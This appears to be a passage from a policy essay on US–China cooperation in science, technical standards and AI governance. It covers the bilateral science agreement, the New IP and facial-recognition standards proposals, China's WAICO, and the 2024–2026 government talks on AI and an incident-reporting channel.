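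The best-known result came in the 1990s, when American and Chinese researchers studied birth defects in the pregnancies of almost 250,000 Chinese women, about half of whom had taken folic acid pills. In the northern study area, defects of the brain and spine affected 4.8 of every 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid, compared with 1.0 among women who took it around the time of conception. In CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy credit a decades-long study with helping to prevent millions of birth defects. They also consider joint influenza surveillance critical to improving the seasonal flu vaccine.

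In 2009 the two governments created the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme that eventually involved more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and companies. Its early work was on cleaner coal, vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. A former Chinese science minister called it a model for the agreement.

Some of this growth resembles the spillover that Lindberg saw among European civil servants, since the sub-agreements had backers in particular agencies and laboratories. But presidents made the largest decisions. Barack Obama, for example, expanded scientific ties to address climate change and disease. The joint commission that oversees the agreement plans and coordinates work but cannot bind either government. In Schmitter's terms, this was spill-around, because the agenda grew while the commission gained no authority.

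### Whether values followed

According to the Congressional Research Service, scientific ties in the 1980s and 1990s were part of a broader American effort to influence how China developed and behaved. The State Department still lists extending American "norms and principles" among the purposes of its science agreements.

Research ethics is the most plausible example of such influence. American rules on human subjects apply abroad when federal health agencies pay for a study, so a Chinese hospital that joins one must have an ethics committee review it. China's health ministry issued national rules on ethics review in 2007 and strengthened them in 2016. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who had studied and worked in the United States, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Chinese investigators found that he had forged his ethics documents, and a court sentenced him to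 three years in prison for conduct that most foreign scientists also condemned. But China also faced pressure from international guidelines and medical journals to adopt ethics review, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed.

Shared professional standards can also coexist with repression. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist, had given DNA samples from other populations to Chinese police researchers, who compared them with DNA from Uyghurs. Kidd said he had assumed the researchers obtained proper consent. This work was not done under the agreement, but it shows how a repressive government can use ordinary scientific cooperation.

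Both countries have become less open with data. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research that the United States had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. China's 2021 data security law made sharing harder. In April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred researchers in China from its controlled-access databases. The two countries' data policies are probably more alike than they were in 2009, but only because both have become more restrictive.

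One gain in openness came without the Chinese government's cooperation. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing readings of fine particles in the air. Residents noticed how much these differed from official reports, and in 2012 a Chinese official complained that the readings were illegal. By early 2013 the government was publishing its own readings for 74 cities. Public pressure seems to have done more to make air quality data public than three decades of joint environmental research.

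### Who gained more

Critics of the agreement argue that China received most of the benefits. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents, tied to joint projects, that China had commercialized without commercial benefit to the United States. American companies complained that the Clean Energy Research Center had shared valuable technology and helped China compete in electric cars. China also sent far more students. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while a reported 469 Americans were studying in China.

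Part of the problem was that the agreement conflicted with Chinese law. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property, explains in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) that the agreement promised to share ownership of joint inventions fairly. But a Chinese regulation gave ownership of any improvement in an imported technology to the party that made it, usually the Chinese one. China's science ministry had negotiated the agreement but could not override the regulation, which came from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Four decades of scientific cooperation had not changed the regulation when China revised it in March 2019, a year after the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

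The 400 patents are weaker evidence than they sound, because China grants hundreds of thousands of patents a year and the count does not show how valuable the 400 were or whether American partners had tried to use the same inventions. Seligsohn and Kennedy argue that the two countries have shared the benefits equitably and that changes made in 2018 now protect intellectual property well. They add that China has become a scientific peer, so American researchers have more to lose by not collaborating.

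Dean Cheng, an analyst at the United States Institute of Peace, told VOA (2024) that the agreement does not guarantee Americans access to Chinese research, while China can learn from the open American system with or without it. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to negotiate better terms. But China's ability to learn without the agreement does not support withdrawing, since China would keep most of its access and the United States might lose some of its own.

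Better records would help settle the argument, but the American government has not kept them. Congress required a report every two years on what China's economy and military gained from the agreement, but repealed the requirement in 2016. That same year, the Government Accountability Office called for better monitoring of the results of joint clean energy programmes. Cohen notes that the 2024 revision still does not require the two sides to exchange information about patents.

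### How research became a security matter

A complaint about national security can justify much more than renegotiating an unequal bargain. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde analysed this difference in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their theory of securitization explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and claims that it requires measures beyond ordinary politics. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim.

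The 2018 amendments were mostly ordinary politics, and officials still treated the dispute over intellectual property as a commercial one they could negotiate. Those negotiations had already led to short extensions in 2016 and 2017. The agreement then expired on 26 October 2017, as the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records, and the two governments revived it the following January with a backdated extension. In September 2018 the Trump administration renewed it for five years with a revised annex on intellectual property.

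The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched that November, was a clearer attempt at securitization. It aimed to stop economic espionage, including by what officials called "non-traditional collectors" in universities. An association of Asian American scholars said in a protest letter, reported by the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, that the programme asked each of the 94 federal prosecutors' districts to bring at least one or two China cases a year. Many of the cases against academics alleged that they had hidden Chinese jobs or funding, not stolen secrets.

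The Justice Department's prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative had mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties, but a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later, after critics had accused it of racial profiling.

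Congress and the agencies that fund research were more receptive. In the 1980s, during the Cold War, Reagan had directed that the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted as far as possible. His directive still applies, but Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* reports that a presidential memorandum of January 2021 treated open research as vulnerable. The Biden administration accepted that view and told agencies to collect more information from universities. Newer rules focus less on the research itself and increasingly on whom a scientist works with.

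By the time the agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, its supporters had to show that it was safe. The State Department obtained two six-month extensions, the first to seek authority to "amend and strengthen" the terms, as Reuters reported. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, and the two sides signed a new protocol on 13 December. According to Xinhua's *China-U.S. science, technology cooperation meets interests of two peoples, international expectations* (2024), the protocol extended the agreement for five years from the date of the lapse.

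Securitization describes only part of this last stage. Diplomats negotiated through normal channels for over a year and produced a narrower agreement rather than an emergency ban. Scientists had lobbied for the renewal, and the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024) welcomed it. As Haas would have expected, groups that benefited from cooperation helped preserve the agreement, but the new text no longer covered much of their work.

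### What the 2024 protocol changed

The State Department says the protocol covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024). ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* includes AI and quantum computing among these technologies. Cohen also finds that the revised agreement avoids sensitive technologies, and that American agencies must first clear projects within their own government. Neither Cohen nor Seligsohn and Kennedy quote a clause that names AI, so the exclusion may depend partly on how officials apply these reviews.

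Seligsohn and Kennedy emphasize other changes. The agreement now covers only government-to-government work in the hard sciences. The old text explicitly included universities and students, and people also saw it as encouraging work in the social sciences and humanities. A new annex calls for transparent and reciprocal data sharing. The agreement also adds protections for scientists, which the United States requested because it was concerned about Americans doing fieldwork in China.

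The protections are weaker than they first appear. Each government "shall" use its best efforts to let the other's scientists and equipment enter and leave promptly, but the article on detention says only that neither "should arbitrarily detain" people or stop them from leaving because of their joint work. In international agreements, "shall" normally expresses an obligation and "should" an expectation. A government can also deny that a detention was arbitrary.

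The data annex is similarly limited. It gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to, and all joint activities must follow each country's laws, including China's data security law. Cohen found another problem in the Chinese translation, which uses a term for lower-ranking rules where the English says "regulations". He worries that a minor Chinese rule could therefore override the agreement's terms on who owns inventions.

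The article on detention is nevertheless the closest the agreement has come to political rights. It came from American mistrust rather than a habit of working together. It protects only people involved in joint projects and does nothing for a Chinese scientist who criticizes the government.

### Joint papers after 2018

China became the leading foreign partner of American researchers in 2015. Since 2018, according to Seligsohn and Kennedy, joint US–China publications have fallen, while China's collaboration with the European Union has continued to grow. The pandemic alone cannot easily explain this difference. Joint papers with federal funding fell from more than 8,800 in 2018 to less than half that number in 2024, according to figures from the House Select Committee on China, which Anue also reports.

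In 2018 NIH began investigating researchers' foreign ties. *The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues, examines publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 100,000 American scientists. It compares scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially after accounting for how often their papers were cited. The comparison removes trends that affected both groups, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of the trade war or China's long border closure.

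Fear seems to be one reason for the decline. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the United States. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that after the China Initiative began, the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. This supports the critics' belief that China benefits from American partners. Together with the American results, it also suggests that cutting research ties harms both countries.

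Most of this decline happened while the agreement was still in force and encouraged cooperation between universities. Investigations, visa restrictions and grant rules affected scientists more directly than the general agreement did. DeMarco similarly argues that changing the agreement will not remove problems it did not cause. An AI pact could have the same weakness. Its text might be sound, but engineers might think it safer for their careers not to use it.

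### Little activity since the renewal

The agreement has produced little visible work since December 2024. In May 2026 ECNS, a Chinese state news service, reviewed US–China scientific contacts in *Shifting tech landscape* (2026). The article listed a seminar on science teaching, an AI-themed student exchange between Yale and Renmin University, and several unofficial forums. It mentioned no new project under the agreement and no meeting of the joint commission, which is supposed to meet every year. Agencies may be continuing older work without publicity.

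The United States has lost some of its capacity to run the agreement. In April 2025 Cohen noted press reports that the State Department would close its office for science agreements. Seligsohn and Kennedy warned that cuts to American research funding threatened any cooperation, and added that NIH had barred its grantees from sharing grant money with foreign partners.

IANS's *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) reports that a funding bill the House passed in January 2026 barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress explicitly authorized it. That office is responsible for carrying out the agreement on the American side, so the restriction is another obstacle to it. Congress first imposed such a restriction in 2011.

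Universities face tighter limits as well. In July 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of 130 foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities, 88 of them Chinese, including newly added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Pentagon cannot fund research at an American university that works with a listed Chinese one. China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" (China Daily, *US urged to end research cooperation curbs*, 2026). In August the Pentagon said it would investigate 30 American schools. In October John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 58 more schools to the list, including Tsinghua University (Reuters, *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*).

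Moolenaar has also sought a wider law. He had earlier proposed denying federal funding to scientists who had worked with Chinese institutions in the previous five years, and almost 800 American academics signed a protest against the proposal. In May 2026 he and Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill that would stop federally funded institutions from conducting joint research, sharing data or publishing papers with Chinese entities on government restricted lists, as Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research* reports. The bill allows some exceptions, including for public health. In October his committee was still pressing Congress to pass it, according to ANI's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*.

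The United States has extended its science agreement with Japan, an ally, indefinitely, with a focus on critical and emerging technologies, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States and Japan Extend Science and Technology Agreement Indefinitely*. Its agreement with China, by contrast, runs until August 2029. If that agreement excludes AI, as the State Department says, the two governments will need a separate agreement, or at least a new exception, to work together on AI safety.

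## Chinese proposals in technical standards bodies

A common worry about international standards bodies is reverse spillover, in which cooperation spreads the authoritarian partner's norms. Chinese companies have used these bodies to propose a new internet protocol and specifications for facial recognition.

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different companies work together or meet the same level of quality. Most are voluntary, but they can still determine what governments buy.

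### How a standard is made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has 194 member states and also admits companies, which pay to take part. Members send written proposals to study groups, where engineers and officials turn them into drafts. If a study group considers a draft ready and purely technical, the ITU publishes it for four weeks, and it becomes an ITU "recommendation" unless someone comments. When a draft affects policy or regulation, governments decide whether to approve it, and any one of them can block it by objecting.

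The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have one member per country, usually a national standards institute, and companies take part through it. A project starts only if members vote for it and several promise to supply experts. A draft later passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 participating countries vote and no one else does, a draft with 21 approvals and 9 objections fails despite its 70 percent support, because 30 percent voted against it. China, like any other member, therefore needs more than a narrow majority to get a standard approved.

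A voluntary standard can become a purchasing requirement. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A ministry with few engineers may also copy a standard into its tender for street cameras. Companies that want the contract have to comply, which gives the company that wrote the standard a head start.

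Technical choices can also have political effects. In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that designers should try to counter. Its engineers have since encrypted more of the internet's traffic, which hinders both spies and censors. A standard requiring every device to identify itself to the network would help both groups, even if its text never mentioned politics.

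### New IP

The internet breaks data into packets, each labelled with the addresses of its sender and destination. Routers pass the packets along on a "best effort" basis, with no promise of when they will arrive. Addresses have a fixed length of 32 bits in the older version of the Internet Protocol (IP) and 128 bits in the newer one, IPv6.

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese state-owned telephone companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP) called New IP. Huawei's engineers argued that remote surgery and holograms would need guaranteed delivery times, and that satellites and small sensors would work better with addresses of different lengths from IP's. In their design, each packet would also carry a "contract" specifying how routers should treat it, for example by delivering it within a certain number of milliseconds.

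To honour such contracts, network operators would have to recognize particular traffic and reserve capacity for it, which would give them more control over traffic on their networks. For security, the designers also wanted the protocol to verify senders and let the network shut off a harmful source. In March 2020 the Financial Times reported fears that this "shut up command" would let a central authority cut off an address.

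The shut-off may have been meant as a defence against attacks. In 2008 a group of mostly American computer scientists had proposed something similar so that the victim of an attack could tell the attacking machine to stop sending data. But a ministry that controlled the shut-off could use it for censorship, and the New IP documents were too vague to establish who would control it.

The IETF told the ITU it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not meet these needs. The Internet Society, Europe's registry of internet addresses, the United States and several European governments also objected. Many of them disliked the venue as much as the design, because governments have the final vote at the ITU, while anyone can take part in the IETF.

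The proposal had stalled by the end of 2020. Huawei continued to promote some of the ideas under other names, and in June 2022 Euractiv reported that China was seeking support from developing countries for "IPv6+", a set of additions to the existing protocol.

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, thought from the start that the alarm was exaggerated. He argued that a protocol succeeds when enough networks choose to use it, and that the ITU cannot force them to. The slow adoption of IPv6 supports his argument. Engineers published its first specification in 1995, and about three decades later only around half of Google's users connect with it. China also censors its internet thoroughly with existing protocols. A new protocol might have made censorship easier for governments with less expertise, but they would first have had to replace much of their equipment.

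### Facial recognition at the ITU

Chinese companies had more success with surveillance standards. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and for monitoring cities and vehicles. The ITU had already approved requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance" in 2015.

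According to the newspaper, the facial recognition draft listed police checks of people in public places as one use and race as one feature a system might record. Critics objected that such drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy. Cameras and software from different companies can work together whether or not the software sorts people by race. If a ministry copies the whole list of features into a tender, its police may receive a capability that no legislature discussed.

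The ITU's rules made it easy for these proposals to advance, because few people with other views attended. Western camera makers did much of their standards work elsewhere, for example in ONVIF, an industry group that Axis, Bosch and Sony founded in 2008. Human rights groups seldom have the money or the access to follow ITU study groups. The Chinese companies may have had to do little persuading to get their texts approved.

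It is harder to show that the texts changed what governments do. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment compiled an index of AI surveillance from public sources and found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. The index records which countries have the technology, not which abuse it, but it shows that many governments were buying these systems before most of the disputed drafts could have taken effect.

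In 2023, Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition technology from China, particularly when they faced unrest. This suggests that demand from governments and Chinese sales did more to spread the technology than ITU documents did.

### AI standards at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC created a joint subcommittee on AI in 2017. Some American analysts warned of Chinese influence because the subcommittee held its first meeting in Beijing the following April and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei. But the American National Standards Institute ran the secretariat, and a Chinese expert led only one of the first five working groups.

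Chinese experts have led some of the subcommittee's projects, such as a 2024 standard on how to organize systems that store and use knowledge. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It requires an organization to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for those systems, and check regularly that its procedures work. Independent auditors can certify that the organization complies.

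The standard has no equivalent of China's national test of whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and auditors do not need to know what a chatbot will say about Tiananmen. This neutrality helps countries with different politics agree on the text, but it also allows a company to be certified while censoring its users. The European Union is writing its own standards for its AI law, partly because the law protects fundamental rights that a general management standard does not cover in enough detail.

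### How much influence China has gained

Estimates of China's influence depend heavily on what researchers count. Nikkei reported in 2020 that China had submitted 830 documents on wired communications to the ITU the year before, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. But this total counts a trivial amendment the same as a new protocol. Some Chinese local governments also pay companies that lead international standards, which encourages those companies to submit more.

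China has also taken on more leadership posts. The US-China Business Council calculated that the number of technical secretariats China held rose by 73 percent at ISO between 2011 and 2020, and by 67 percent at IEC between 2012 and 2020. Both increases started from a low base, and China still ran fewer ISO secretariats than Germany or the United States. Chinese nationals led ISO from 2015 to 2017, IEC from 2020 to 2022 and the ITU from 2015 to 2022. In September 2022 the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin won the ITU's top post with 139 of 172 votes, defeating a Russian candidate.

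China's share of published standards suggests a more modest influence. By Chinese estimates from around 2020, China had led less than 2 percent of all ISO and IEC standards. That figure understates its current influence because it includes decades of standards written before China took much part. A better measure would follow each country's proposals from a given year, count how many became standards, and check how many companies and governments used them. The last step matters most for judging whether norms have spread, but it is also the hardest to measure.

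Emily Taylor, Stacie Hoffmann and Dominique Lazanski argued in *Standardising the Splinternet* (2020) that China was using technical standards to promote a more centralized and controllable internet. New IP fits their argument, and so does the decision to propose it at the ITU, where governments have more power. Chinese companies can also face political pressure over their votes. In 2018 Lenovo's founder had to defend the company publicly after Chinese internet users accused it of voting against a Huawei-backed technology for 5G phones in 2016.

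Matt Sheehan and two co-authors were less alarmed in a 2021 Carnegie analysis of China's new standards strategy. The strategy also aimed for China to adopt more than 85 percent of suitable international standards at home by 2025, so much of the intended influence was on China itself. Most companies, Chinese or not, want standards that favour their own patents and products. For example, commercial interest seems enough to explain a proposal on knowledge systems.

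Both accounts can be right about different proposals. A company may propose a surveillance standard only to sell cameras, but its largest customer at home is often the police, so the standard may still reflect what the police want. The functions the standard would require matter more than the company's motive.

### Western governments promote norms too

The European Commission's 2022 standardization strategy openly aims to promote European values through technical standards. The United States published its own standards strategy in 2023. European standards have also long specified how telephone networks should let police intercept calls, although European law requires the police to have legal authorization.

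In 2005 ISO and IEC included a method for generating random numbers in an encryption standard. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later led most experts to conclude that the US National Security Agency had built a weakness into the method that would let the agency read encrypted messages. This example is worse than the Chinese surveillance proposals, whose purpose was at least open. It also damaged American influence. When the agency later proposed two new encryption methods, experts from several countries, including American allies, distrusted them, and ISO rejected them in 2018.

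The norms in these examples are not all equivalent. People who care about privacy have good reason to prefer encryption to a database that records race. But a democracy that promotes its own values through standards cannot object to China merely for doing the same, so it has to explain what is wrong with the particular norm China is promoting.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. An official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

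Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai the next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

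More countries soon signed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts Russia among the Asian members. The list includes democracies such as Brazil and South Africa as well as Cuba and Belarus. India is missing, as Ludovika points out, and so is every member of the G7 and the European Union.

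China wants to change that. In October 2026 the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, reported that Beijing had invited the European Commission to join. The European Union had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains.

WAICO's founding agreement creates a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. The council can set up working groups and admit observers. SESEC reports that the organization upholds the UN Charter and promises respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Its work is supposed to include training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's functions.

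Sovereignty is the clearest political norm in the project. A commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) placed non-interference "at the core of" the project's mission and praised its commitment to data sovereignty, the principle that each state controls data within its borders. Poorer countries can use this principle to bargain with foreign technology companies, but governments can also use it to obtain their citizens' messages and reject outside criticism.

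WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. On 6 November, China's legislature approved the decision to ratify the agreement. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify, that the organization now had 38 founding members, and that its formal establishment was continuing, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. The Russian business site Klerk says that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

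The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article, argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without formal authority. It could train officials who later write their countries' rules, or recommend Chinese systems that already follow Chinese standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will have a real say or simply adopt standards led by China. WAICO is still too new for the evidence to settle this.

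### Competition or reverse spillover

Reverse spillover, strictly defined, occurs when cooperation on a technical task leads at least one country to adopt an authoritarian norm it would otherwise have rejected. New IP does not meet this definition because the other members did not accept it. The ITU surveillance standards come closer, since the ITU approved some of them, but there is little evidence that they changed any government's policy. Most of this record is better described as open competition within a shared forum, where China has sometimes prevailed on standards its rivals did not contest.

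WAICO competes with those forums from outside. If Russia or Belarus adopts its guidelines, little will have changed, because both already favour strong state control of information. Brazil and South Africa would be a better test, because both have privacy laws that limit what the state and companies can do with personal data. If either weakened those protections to follow a WAICO guideline, that would be reverse spillover.

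Unlike these bodies, a bilateral AI safety pact would have only two parties, so China could not outvote the United States, but American negotiators also would not have dozens of other delegations to help them notice a bad clause. The definitions would need the most care. If the pact defined an "AI incident" to include content that threatens social stability, for example, an American company might have to tell Beijing that Chinese dissidents were using its model. As with common tests, negotiators could avoid this by leaving political content out of the pact.

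## Government talks on AI between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the dangers of AI in 2024. Since then the two governments have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and have promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US government says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other major military decisions. The record covers only two and a half years, but it is the most direct evidence so far of whether a narrow agreement on AI leads to a broader one.

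### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

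*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the talks and recalled that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In its public summary, the Chinese side sternly criticized American restrictions and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

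Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials see American proposals to restrict a technology "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, because Washington had banned sales of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China in October 2022, and a proposal for safety limits could easily look like another way to hold Chinese companies back. Sullivan also thought Chinese officials found the loss of control over AI a rather abstract worry, because their companies were putting AI into factories and services instead of racing to build the most general system possible.

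Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Sullivan's view. He thinks that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal, and that Chinese engineers follow American work closely. If Sullivan is right, Chinese interest in safety should grow as Chinese models become more capable, but if Remler is right, Beijing may have understood the risks all along and played them down to win concessions.

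In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, though people often describe it that way. A military could use AI to judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile and still comply, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

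Sullivan nevertheless called it "a breaking of the seal". He urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest, and it lapsed.

### Washington returns to the talks

Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, revived the talks. Officials and companies regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could find and exploit security flaws so well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. American officials quietly began discussing an emergency channel with China before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

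Chinese researchers had also changed their approach. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said its results were similar to Anthropic's. The tests are better evidence of Chinese concern than a diplomat's assurance would be, because the lab ran them for its own purposes.

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May. Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trump confirmed in July that he and Xi had discussed AI.

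Some Chinese commentators expected little from the talks. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, who predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on chips. He thought Trump wanted a diplomatic success before the November midterm elections and that Washington would contain China more openly afterward.

### Two versions of the September agreement

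The agreement came out of trade negotiations held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue within the trade consultations and held its first session there. Trump and Xi announced the results at the end of that week.

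The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The two governments' accounts are similar on the practical points.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
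| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Starting date for the channel | None | None |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence". Among AI researchers, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American text would not cover incidents involving ordinary models. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so the difference probably won't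 matter unless one government wants an excuse for not reporting an incident.

The wording on the wider relationship may matter more. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American phrase was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect includes respecting "each country's choice of social system". Washington has not accepted his definition, and the added word has not changed American policy. But Beijing can now cite a word in an American document that it interprets as a promise not to seek value convergence.

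The two governments also disagree about whether the talks should grow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Wang told American visitors in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). Guo had already called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have a central role.

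China is asking for wider cooperation and the United States is refusing, whereas supporters of spillover usually imagine a democracy drawing in an authoritarian state. China has practical reasons to ask, since it has the support of many United Nations members and global rules could restrain American companies while they are ahead.

### What an incident channel needs

In the September agreement, the two governments promised to create a channel but did not set one up. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The Cold War hotline could begin with a few machines and a cable because the leaders using it already knew what they wanted to say, but governments often don't know about an AI incident until a company tells them.

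Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and it counts a loss of control as one only if it kills or injures someone. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines in hours, but they mainly cover attacks on a company's own network.

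The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) getting into computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, since a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to report it.

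Triolo also thinks each side would need technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution, who could quickly judge a report and write a message that engineers in the other country can use.

Finally, the channel has to protect secrets, and Triolo thinks its survival in tense periods depends on how well it does this. For the related talks on testing models, Singer suggests that the two sides could compare how they organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Similar limits would work for incident reports, which can describe what a model did without explaining how to build it.

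### A hypothetical intrusion

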